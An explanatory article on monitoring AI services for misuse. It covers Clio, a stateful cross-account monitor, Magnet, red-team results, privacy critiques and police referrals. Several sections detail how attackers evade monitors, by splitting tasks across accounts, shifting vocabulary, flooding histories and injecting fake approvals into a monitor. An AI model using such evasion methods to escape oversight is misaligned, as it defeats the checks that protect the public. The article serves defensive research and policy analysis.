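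Police reports are less automatic in practice than in the 2024 proposal. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says only that the company may notify law enforcement in egregious cases. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation into events in the summer of 2025. OpenAI banned these users but, according to the Journal, didn't tell the authorities. The company says it refers such requests when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. Most of the questions concerned poisons, and asking a question is far less than building a weapon. Still, experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", so the bans didn't stop users from getting help. Redwood's rule about open FBI investigations also depends on referrals, because it can't take effect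 if the FBI never hears about the users.

A single detection does not always lead to a ban. Anthropic blocked many requests from a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for missiles. The group hid its purpose, split the work across sessions, and continued long enough to test-fire a guided rocket, though the test appears to have failed. Anthropic then banned the accounts it could link to the group, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

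Companies also have a commercial reason to ban cautiously. One commenter on the Redwood proposal noted that a biology student banned by mistake may switch to a rival with looser monitoring. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a process that makes more allowance for mistakes than Redwood's, because people review flagged activity in context and users can appeal. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

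### The exchange with O'Gara

Greenblatt first made the argument in a comment on a post by the researcher Aidan O'Gara, who wanted more work on robustness. O'Gara liked the plan, particularly its identity checks, human review and separate biology model, but pointed out that it still depended on automated monitors, and that attacks on detection systems often had success rates of 50% to 100%.

Greenblatt agreed that more robust models and monitors would help considerably, but doubted that the plan *needed* them. He argued that the attackers behind those success rates had probably been able to try repeatedly, and hadn't faced the kind of ensemble he had in mind. O'Gara accepted this about that paper, but replied that others had done about as well against Claude, which had several layers of defence. However, as far as O'Gara knew, Claude's users weren't banned for attempting misuse. Nobody had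 tested the plan's use of bans, and O'Gara expected it to help a lot.

O'Gara also conceded that the required performance was modest, and that Claude 2 could probably catch 5% of dangerous requests while flagging no more than one safe request in a thousand. But O'Gara worried that future monitors might do worse, because models that accept images are harder to defend and attackers might learn to evade monitors more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt answered that some of the biology monitors could ignore images, since the model's written replies alone should usually reveal the problem.

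Greenblatt and O'Gara left the remaining questions to experiment. Greenblatt said that a red team could prove him wrong by defeating every countermeasure under realistic conditions. O'Gara suggested simulating the whole problem a company faces, with a trillion requests, 100 of them malicious, and a limited budget for human review.

Harmful requests would be so rare in that simulation that auditors who read a billion requests, 0.1% of the total, would see only five malicious ones at a 5% catch rate. Redwood intended the 0.1% rate for a biology endpoint with far less traffic, where harmful requests should make up a larger share.

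### Limits of the proposal

Monitoring can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, so Greenblatt and Shlegeris would prevent the release of dangerous models' weights, at least until society has strong defences against bioweapons. Fine-tuning, the extra training that customers can give a hosted model, causes a subtler problem. A customer could train the model on information that the monitors lack, and the monitors might then fail to recognize a dangerous answer. One remedy would be to allow fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts.

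The proposal also works less well if a model can cause serious harm with between one and 30 very good answers, such as a strong overall plan or directions to exactly the right source. A monitor that catches 5% of harmful requests would stop an attacker who needs one request 5% of the time, and an attacker who needs 30 requests 79% of the time. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that such answers would help terrorists much, but acknowledge that the whole disagreement might depend on this question.

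Another commenter thought the problem would grow as models overtook human experts. Attackers might then need only a few answers, and governments would have a reason to attack the model too. Greenblatt agreed, but thought this might happen only after AI had transformed the world. He worried about one exception, a system that designs drugs, viruses or proteins with little human help, though a person might be able to screen every request to such a specialized system. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on one such skill, designing DNA sequences that bind to particular proteins. The model fell well short of the company's threshold for significant capability, which was to beat a freely available design program 80% of the time.

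Finally, the provider has to read what its customers write. In the biology design, this mostly affects people who have applied for a special product, but in the cybercrime design it affects everyone who uses the main product. Redwood Research accepts that privacy concerns could prevent this. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would remove some personal information before an audit, but they think people should stop expecting requests to powerful models to be private and treat them more like emails to a contractor.

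## How a fleet-wide monitor works

Redwood Research's monitors can judge requests one at a time because the provider knows who sent each one. To find a harmful task that someone has split across several accounts, a provider has to compare sessions with one another. A large fleet produces too many sessions to compare directly, since ten million sessions form about 50 trillion pairs.

Fleet-wide monitors usually group related sessions using *embeddings*, which are lists of several hundred numbers that a model computes from text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can find related sessions by comparing the numbers before any person or large model reads the sessions together. Anthropic does this in batches after the sessions have taken place, whereas Brown and colleagues do it while each request is pending.

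### Clio: sorting conversations after the event

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the offline system, which Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude and to search for misuse. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. It processes a sample of conversations in five steps.

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku in the original version, summarizes each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. It can also answer set questions, such as how concerning the conversation is on a scale of 1 to 5.
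2. An embedding model turns each summary into 768 numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places k centre points among them, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. A larger model names and describes each group. It sees 50 summaries from inside the group and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the label captures what sets the group apart.
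4. Clio drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model gathers neighbouring groups under broader headings, then gathers those headings in turn. An analyst can start from a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because an attacker could use them to work out how much similar traffic can pass before it shows up as a separate group.

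Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the process costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, nearly all of it for the summaries. At that price, a provider could process 10 million sessions for about $4,900. But the estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, and an agent's session can be far longer.

Anthropic's staff checked samples by hand to test the accuracy of each step. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong there. The team also generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on topics it had chosen in advance. Clio placed 94% of them under the correct heading out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second artificial set about harmful subjects, which are the ones a safety team most needs to sort correctly. Tamkin and colleagues attribute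 the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlap between the headings.

All these tests concern sorting by topic. None measured whether a coordinated attack hidden in ordinary traffic would form a visible group, so Clio has no published recall figure for attacks.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also warns that Clio's labels tend to overstate harm, because the prompts encourage the model to name harmful behaviour clearly, and that two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use a group's size to measure how common a harm is.

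Clio's main weakness as a monitor is that it finds only patterns that many conversations share. Suppose a provider samples one million of its 10 million sessions, and an attacker's campaign spans 50. About five of the attacker's sessions would be in the sample, and they would probably go unnoticed in a much larger group. Clio is better suited to detecting high-volume abuse. For example, it found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam.

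A fleet-wide monitor can also help improve guards that judge one conversation at a time. Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with Claude's own concern scores, group by group, across 500,000 conversations. The two mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had often flagged people who wanted help with their résumés and had missed sexually explicit text in translation requests.

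### When staff can look at individual accounts

When used for research, Clio protects privacy in four steps. It summarizes conversations without private details, drops small groups, labels the remaining groups without private details, and finally uses a model to delete any label that still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues tested these steps on 5,000 conversations with an automated auditor. They found information that could identify a person or small group in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final labels. Whether this protection is sufficient is disputed.

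For safety work, Anthropic switches off two of the four steps, the minimum group size and the final deletion, because an investigator may be looking for a handful of accounts acting together. The results can also be traced to individual accounts, so only a few authorized staff can see them.

According to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the research, these staff look for groups whose labels suggest a violation, such as "incite hateful behavior", and then identify accounts for further review. Designated members of the team may read the flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically based on Clio's groups, because a suspicious group may include an innocent user's conversation. It also excludes some customers from the analysis, including trusted organizations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data.

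### A stateful monitor that works in real time

Brown and colleagues built a monitor to detect a distributed attack while it is under way and refuse the next request.

When request t arrives, a standard monitor, which is a language model, reads it together with its conversation so far and gives this text, x_t, a suspicion score s_t between 0 and 1. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, e_t.

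The system then looks for earlier sessions on similar subjects, from any account. It doesn't compare the new request with each of them. It maintains M_t clusters, each summarized by a *centroid*, c_j, which represents the cluster's typical embedding, and picks the closest one:

j* = argmax_j ⟨e_t, c_j⟩

The brackets stand for a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. Here a larger value means greater similarity. If the highest value is below a threshold, τ_route, the request starts a new cluster with e_t as its centroid. Otherwise it joins cluster j*, and the system updates that cluster's centroid.

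Each cluster also has an *evidence buffer*, which stores earlier requests with their suspicion scores, removes duplicates and puts the most suspicious first. The buffer makes the monitor stateful. It can trigger a review when the k highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and enough of the earlier entries are individually suspicious. For example, if k is five and the threshold is 2, five requests from five accounts that score 0.45 each add up to 2.25 and trigger a review, although a guard that blocks at 0.8 would have let them all through. A single request can also trigger a review if its score is high but not high enough for refusal.

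A second language model, the cross-context monitor, does the review. It reads the current request alongside the most suspicious entries in the buffer, each labeled with the session it came from, and decides whether to allow the request. It is instructed to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one, and to ignore any commands in the evidence.

The system connects requests by their content, so it never needs to know who owns the accounts. It does depend on the parts of an attack resembling one another. Brown and colleagues argue that they usually do, because the parts keep features of the shared goal even when the attacker disguises each one.

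### Why not compare everything?

The time that the monitor spends on each request is

T_t = O(1) + O(d·M_t + M_t log M_t) + q_t·C_cc

where O(…) means "grows in proportion to". The first term is the standard monitor, whose cost doesn't depend on the amount of earlier traffic. The second covers the comparison with M_t centroids, each a list of d numbers, and the sorting of the results. In the third, C_cc is the cost of a cross-context review, and q_t is 1 if the request needs one and 0 if it doesn't.

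Re-clustering all N_t earlier transcripts whenever a request arrives would instead cost O(d·N_t²). Even a search through all of them for the closest matches would cost O(d·N_t). With 10 million transcripts, embeddings of 1,000 numbers and 10,000 clusters, the approximate number of operations per request would be:

- Re-clustering everything: 10^17.
- Searching every transcript: 10^10.
- Comparing with the centroids: 10^7.

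The saving lasts only while clusters remain far fewer than transcripts, which is why the system merges clusters that keep attracting the same requests.

A provider could also skip the clusters and give one model the entire log. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this with Claude models. A monitor that read every prompt from every session, in order, lost about half its recall when the test moved to attacks that were invisible within any one session. The signal was too diluted for the model to find, even though the logs fitted comfortably into its context window. The only monitor whose recall held up was one that showed the same model just the 50 highest-ranked fragments. This result supports selecting evidence before a model reads it, though each of the two test sets had only 54 scenarios and Azarafrooz presents them as a first look.

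### The experiment

To test their monitor, Brown and colleagues built a distributed attack in which a supervising model hands out disguised pieces of a hacking exercise to separate agents that never see the whole task. The weak model they used as supervisor couldn't solve any of the exercises alone, but solved 37% of them this way. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught the attack only 20% of the time. It almost always caught an attack that split the task up within a single conversation.

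The researchers then hid 50 such attacks in recorded traffic from coding agents and web chats. The easier condition had ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, and the harder one had 100. They repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. They compared the stateful monitor with a standard monitor that used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the same safety instructions.

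| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, set to match that recall | 85.0% | 9.01% |

In the harder condition, memory raised recall by about 11 percentage points at the same false positive rate, enough to catch five or six more campaigns in a set of 50. Alternatively, a provider could use memory to keep recall at 85% while refusing fewer than half as many harmless conversations.

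However, a campaign counts as "caught" if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. This definition is generous because the attacker's other accounts can carry on unless the provider uses the cluster to find and ban them.

The more sensitive stateful monitor also caught campaigns earlier. On one measure of delay in the harder condition, the number of harmful turns before detection fell from 37.2 with the standard monitor to 25.4. Part of that gain may come from missing fewer campaigns, since a missed campaign is counted as if it were detected on the campaign's last turn. Even with the improvement, an attacker who needs only a handful of successful steps would have finished before detection.

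The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, and the rest waited noticeably longer, mostly for a cross-context review.

### What 1.47% means for a whole fleet

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly stop 147,000 conversations a day on a fleet that handles 10 million. If that day's traffic contained ten distributed campaigns, the monitor would catch six or seven. It would interrupt nearly 30 times as many people as Anthropic's latest request-level guard, which refuses 0.05% of traffic. A provider could lower the false positive rate further, but recall had already fallen from 85.0% to 65.8% as the rate went from 4.30% to 1.47%. At 0.05%, recall would presumably be much lower.

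Sending the alarms to people instead wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Reviewing 147,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 12,250 hours, a day's work for about 1,500 reviewers. Another automatic check would probably need new information, such as the customer's identity or history, to reduce the number much. Reviewers could also assess whole clusters, as Anthropic's staff do with Clio, so that one decision covers many conversations.

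The test may overstate the false positive rate in some respects. Its policy was deliberately strict, and its harmless traffic was largely coding work, which looks more like hacking than most chatbot requests do. A provider could run the monitor only on sessions that a lightweight classifier had marked as related to cybersecurity. If those sessions made up 5% of traffic, a false positive rate of 1.47% would mean 7,350 false alarms a day, although the rate would probably be higher on such traffic.

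In another respect, the test was too easy. It used about 100 harmless sessions for each harmful one, but if 100 sessions in 10 million were harmful, there would be about 100,000. Brown and colleagues found that the stateful monitor's advantage narrowed as the number of harmless sessions per harmful one grew, and they didn't test it near 100,000.

For now, these results support using cross-account evidence to decide what to investigate. Automatically refusing requests based on this evidence makes sense mainly when the possible harm is severe enough to justify many mistaken refusals, or when an earlier filter has removed most of the harmless traffic.

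### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers tried to defeat successive versions of the system over two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see each request's suspicion score and cluster, and could reset the monitor's memory, so they had far more information than a real attacker would.

Brown and colleagues found two main failures. Changes in vocabulary could scatter the parts of an attack across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory and cause false alarms. In response, they began assigning each request to a set of related clusters instead of one, and tightened the rules on which evidence reaches the cross-context monitor.

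Memory also gives attackers a new target, because the cross-context monitor reads text that they wrote. Some red-teamers tried to mislead it with fake approvals and classifier results. The system caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). Azarafrooz warns that when a monitor reads a full log, turns that are harmless in separate sessions can combine into a prompt injection against the monitor.

Unexpectedly, the system also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak try many variants, often under new user IDs, and the variants tend to fall into the same clusters. The monitor flagged these requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while more text within a single conversation helped only up to a point. This partly supports Redwood Research's argument that attackers expose themselves while they practise. But the red-teamers focused on a small set of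 hacking exercises, so their attempts were probably easier to group than those of attackers with unrelated aims.

### Magnet: what has this account collected?

Clustering works poorly if the parts of an attack have little in common. For example, a phishing attack needs both the text of an email and a web form that collects passwords, but the two don't look much alike. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) handles this by keeping an inventory for each account.

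Experts first break each type of attack down into the capabilities it requires. A language model then reads the assistant's side of every session and marks which of these capabilities the user obtained. It doesn't see the user's messages, because a user can lie about a purpose, whereas the outputs show what the user actually received. Session j therefore produces a list of zeros and ones, v_j, and the account's inventory is

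V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n

An entry in V is 1 if any session has ever supplied the corresponding capability. If an attack has three components and an account's sessions produce 100, 010 and 100, V is 110, which means the account has two of the three components. The provider chooses what fraction of an attack's components raises a flag.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. A ranked memory based on Azarafrooz's design, but limited to 20 messages, caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. For all three, around 95% of the flags were correct. These percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, in which Magnet caught 126 attacks and the ranked memory caught 121. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and the choice between the two methods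 of doing so mattered much less.

Magnet's advantage was clearer when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall was 66%, compared with 43% for the ranked memory. Copies can push other evidence out of a limited memory, but they add nothing to an inventory.

The share of correct flags wouldn't stay this high in a real fleet, where attackers are rare. On the same reading of the percentages, Magnet wrongly flagged six of the 168 harmless histories, or 3.6%. In a fleet of a million accounts, that rate would produce about 36,000 false flags.

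Long-standing customers may be a particular problem because an inventory never shrinks. Over a year of legitimate work, a web developer could collect most of the components of a phishing attack. Isak and Dressman found that mixing ordinary sessions into attackers' histories changed performance little, so attackers can't easily hide that way. But this test didn't measure how many busy, innocent accounts would eventually cross the threshold.

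Magnet also recognizes only attacks that experts have described in advance, and its tests assume that an attacker uses only one account. Someone with five accounts would have five partial inventories. The stateful monitor can connect similar requests from different accounts, and Magnet can connect dissimilar requests from the same account, but an attacker who spreads dissimilar parts across several accounts could evade both.

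### Flagging an attack at the right moment

A monitor that blocks requests also has to act at the right time. The October 2026 benchmark from Pramod and colleagues measures timing by marking a *harm window* in each harmful transcript. The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a first flag at message 71 would come too late.

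On tasks that a user split up within one conversation, one of the best monitors flagged 93% of harmful transcripts at some point, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 50%. Most of the misplaced flags came too early. On prompt injection, the best monitor's first flag fell inside the window 95% of the time, even though the typical window was two messages long.

The 50% figure may be somewhat too low or too high. Language models decided where each window opened, and in a check on 40 transcripts, two of them chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. But Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the same transcripts they used to report results. With thresholds fixed beforehand, scores for one of the main models fell by about 12 points on average.

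The benchmark tests monitors on one transcript at a time, so it can't show whether a monitor would find an attack spread across accounts. It does reveal a kind of false alarm that a fleet-wide monitor could also produce if it starts from similar suspicion scores. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these in most of the models tested, partly because they were reacting to how dangerous the conversation sounded. Pramod and colleagues caution against treating high scores on the usual measures as evidence that such monitors are ready to block real traffic.

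## The case against population-level surveillance

A monitor has to keep some information about each session to connect it with others. Critics object to this on privacy grounds, because most of the people whose words a provider stores have done nothing wrong. They also object to the power that monitoring gives a single company over everyone who depends on its models. Better encryption could address the privacy objection without reducing that power.

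### What providers keep

OpenAI monitors what users write and how they behave with automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. The staff who review flagged chats have limited access and must follow confidentiality rules. Software therefore processes far more than people read. Whether that harms anyone depends largely on what the provider keeps, because a stored transcript can embarrass a user in a way that a score deleted a second later can't.

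Under the consumer terms Anthropic introduced in August 2025, it may keep chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them. Otherwise, when a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days. But if a classifier flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Most alarms in a large fleet are false unless a second check removes them, so these longer periods may affect mainly harmless users.

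Businesses can often get stricter terms on data retention. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it approves some customers for *zero data retention*, which keeps their text out of those logs. A guard that checks each request still works for these customers, but nobody can later compare their exchanges with others. These accounts also attract thieves, because an intruder who steals a customer's password gets the same confidentiality.

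Even a 30-day log shows only part of a slow project. If someone spends 90 days on a weapon, investigators can never see more than a third of the work at once.

The usual reply to the privacy objection is that a provider can keep less data, but deleting conversations also makes it harder to clear users of false accusations. Magnet's inventory, which records only which components of an attack an account has obtained, is an extreme example. With 200 components on the list, it takes 25 bytes per account, so the records of 10 million accounts would total 250 megabytes and contain none of their conversations. If a web developer's inventory resembled a phisher's, neither the developer nor a human reviewer could show that the purpose was honest, because the transcripts would be gone.

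### Courts and governments

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a New York magistrate judge handling *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that ordinary ChatGPT users had deleted themselves, but not those of enterprise customers or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September, but it had to keep what it had already preserved. In November, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

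The users weren't parties to the case, which had nothing to do with safety. The case supports the critics' claim that a log kept for one purpose becomes available for others. It also shows that a contract under which the data never exists protects a customer better than a promise to delete it.

Police and other agencies can also request user data. OpenAI discloses it to governments only under valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The figures below combine OpenAI's report for late 2025, which also lists how many requests led to disclosure, with the newer totals in its *Trust & transparency*. Content requests are for what people wrote or received, and non-content requests are for other account information.

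| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Of these, requests that led to disclosure | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Government requests for content nearly doubled in six months, but the numbers are still very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The content disclosures in late 2025 concerned only 84 accounts. For now, this part of the privacy case rests more on what governments could request than on what they have obtained.

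### The Tumbler Ridge account

Providers also send information to the police without waiting for a request. The best-known dispute concerns a case in which OpenAI chose not to.

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier, and its staff had considered a police referral at the time, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that around a dozen employees reviewed the account's activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it.

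O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers a case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported this account under the new rules. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

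The province has since sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports. Its attorney general has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, cautions against closer monitoring and earlier reporting by providers. Geist accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but would judge OpenAI on whether it had a sound process and followed it. If the threshold for reporting is too low, harmless users could face police investigations "or worse". Because nearly everything people write passes through some company's servers, a reporting duty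 for chatbots would presumably spread to email, text messages and stored documents. Geist told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*).

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, adds that mandatory reporting is a last resort that happens only when harm is close and does not address the product's design. The centre takes seriously OpenAI's reason for caution, that an unannounced police visit to a young person can do harm.

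### How many reports would be right?

In hindsight, the one account whose owner went on to kill stands out. Judging the threshold requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally worrying but belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and OpenAI hasn't published that number.

Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom plan an attack in a given year. A careful process that refers 80% of the planners and one in a million harmless users to the police would produce 40 correct reports and about 500 mistaken ones. A looser process that refers 90% of the planners and ten in a million harmless users would produce 45 correct reports and about 5,000 mistaken ones. The police would learn of five more real plans and investigate about 4,500 more innocent people. Some would consider that justified if it prevented a massacre, but the extra cases could also make the real ones harder to find.

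OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Either a very good or a very poor process could produce that number. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The most useful figure the report could include is the share of referrals that police found credible.

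Reports about child sexual exploitation are far more common than referrals for violence. OpenAI sent 126,597 of them to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026. In those cases the material itself is often illegal, and software can match it against known files, whereas a referral for violence is a prediction about a person based on what they typed.

Some predictions seem to have been good. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and planned to wait for her in a car park. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he owned no guns, and nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan. But his former girlfriend, who had no part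 in these conversations, had at least as much at stake as he did, and an account of surveillance that considers only the user's privacy leaves out people like her.

Another Florida case is more troubling for defenders of monitoring. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that a woman who had treated Claude like a diary was arrested after its safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office. The account comes from an arrest report, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). If the report is accurate, the system worked as intended, and she didn't realize anyone might read what she wrote.

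### Canada's proposed law

Instead of mandatory reporting, Geist would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their reports to the authorities. A Canadian bill introduced in June 2026 takes up part of this idea. It would require regulated services to describe any protocols for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often they use them, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a guide by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* reports that the bill would also create a regulator, which could issue guidance on when a service should contact the police.

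Other parts of the bill have drawn the objection that they require surveillance, which disclosure was supposed to avoid. Section 51 would require chatbots to interrupt a conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to harm themselves or to kill or seriously injure someone. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies would have to monitor everything to find these conversations, and that the penalties would narrow what people can discuss.

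Software would have to read every chat, as the argument claims, but a request-level guard could do that without keeping the text, so the duty to interrupt doesn't by itself require a central archive. The worry about penalties is harder to answer, because a company that faces fines and lawsuits over the threats it misses, and nothing comparable over innocent people it reports, has a reason to report too much.

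The Department of Justice Canada statement *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill engages. The minister must prepare such a statement for every government bill, and listing a right doesn't mean that the bill violates it. Parliament of Canada's page for the bill, *Safe Social Media Act*, placed it at second reading in the House of Commons. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a guide by the law firm Osler, notes that the bill's precise scope will depend on regulations that the government has yet to draft.

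### Summaries with a guarantee

Perhaps a provider could learn what it needs from the fleet without learning about individuals. Clio attempts this, but its privacy protection is supported by tests rather than formal proof. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to a system that writes free text. Their standard for privacy is demanding, and treats information as private if it points to a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

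The best-known formal guarantee is *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Take a set of records D, and a second set D′ that is identical except that it lacks everything from one account. A procedure M, which adds some randomness to its results, is differentially private if for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

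and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, including or removing a person's entire history can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. At ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.1, so an outsider who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether that person was there.

Adding randomness makes published counts less accurate. A provider reporting how many accounts discussed a topic can add noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is one account at ε = 1 and ten accounts at ε = 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters for a topic with 5,000 accounts, but it is twice the true count for a topic with five. The noise must also grow if one person can affect many counts. If each account may appear under 20 topics, the average error at ε = 0.1 rises to 200. Repeated reports also weaken the privacy guarantee. By the simplest calculation,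 thirty daily reports at ε = 1 guarantee no more privacy than one report at ε = 30.

This loss of detail sets a limit on catching attackers, which follows from the definition. Suppose an investigator sees only a differentially private summary and tries to tell whether a campaign is present. If the campaign uses k accounts and the investigator's test has false positive rate α, then

recall ≤ e^(kε) · α

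With ε = 1 and α = 0.1%, the test has at most a 0.27% chance of detecting a campaign that uses one account. The ceiling rises to about 15% for five accounts and nearly 100% for seven. At the stricter setting of ε = 0.1, the ceiling is about 15% even for 50 accounts. A better algorithm can't raise these ceilings, because a summary that revealed a lone attacker could also reveal a lone patient.

Researchers at Google showed in 2025 that a version of Clio's pipeline can meet the guarantee. Their system, Urania, selects keywords for each group of conversations with added noise, and a model then writes the group's label from those keywords without seeing the conversations. A provider could use such a system for research or to learn that a new kind of jailbreak has become popular, but not to decide whom to ban. The system also protects people only from readers of the summary, since the provider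 still holds the original chats unless it deletes them.

### Services that lock the provider out

Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to the provider, but the model needs the decrypted text to respond. Methods for computing on encrypted text exist but are far too slow for large models. Several companies use sealed hardware instead.

A special processor keeps its memory encrypted so that the server's owner can't inspect it. When the processor starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved versions. If the fingerprint is on the list, the device encrypts the request so that only this software can open it. Apple launched such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It handles requests from Apple's devices, deletes the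 data after answering, and gives Apple's staff no way to log in and view it.

This protection has limits. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from several makers' sealed processors using cheap equipment attached to the memory. Such attacks require physical access, which the company running a data centre has. Even so, the hardware protects users much better than a privacy policy alone.

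A provider that can't read its users' chats can't do most of what fleet-wide monitoring requires. A guard can still run inside the sealed processor and refuse dangerous requests, so per-instance robustness is still possible. But engineers wouldn't see the jailbreaks that got past the guard, so they couldn't use them to improve it.

In principle, the sealed software could do some of the monitoring itself, keeping an inventory for each account and revealing nothing until the account crossed a threshold. Users would want to inspect the rule that could expose them, but an attacker could inspect it too and stay just below the threshold. A trusted auditor could check the rule on the public's behalf, but users would again have to trust someone.

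People who don't trust any provider can run a model on their own hardware, where no provider can see what they do. Critics argue that this undermines monitoring, because strict surveillance drives away careful attackers and leaves the company watching everyone else. This argument would be decisive if all attackers were careful, but the missile developers in Yemen kept using Claude even as Anthropic blocked many of their requests. Models that fit on private hardware are also usually weaker than the best hosted ones, so attackers who switch to them tend to lose capability. Monitoring can still stop people who are careless or need the strongest model, but a provider shouldn't assume that the traffic it sees is representative of misuse in general.

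### One mistake, everywhere at once

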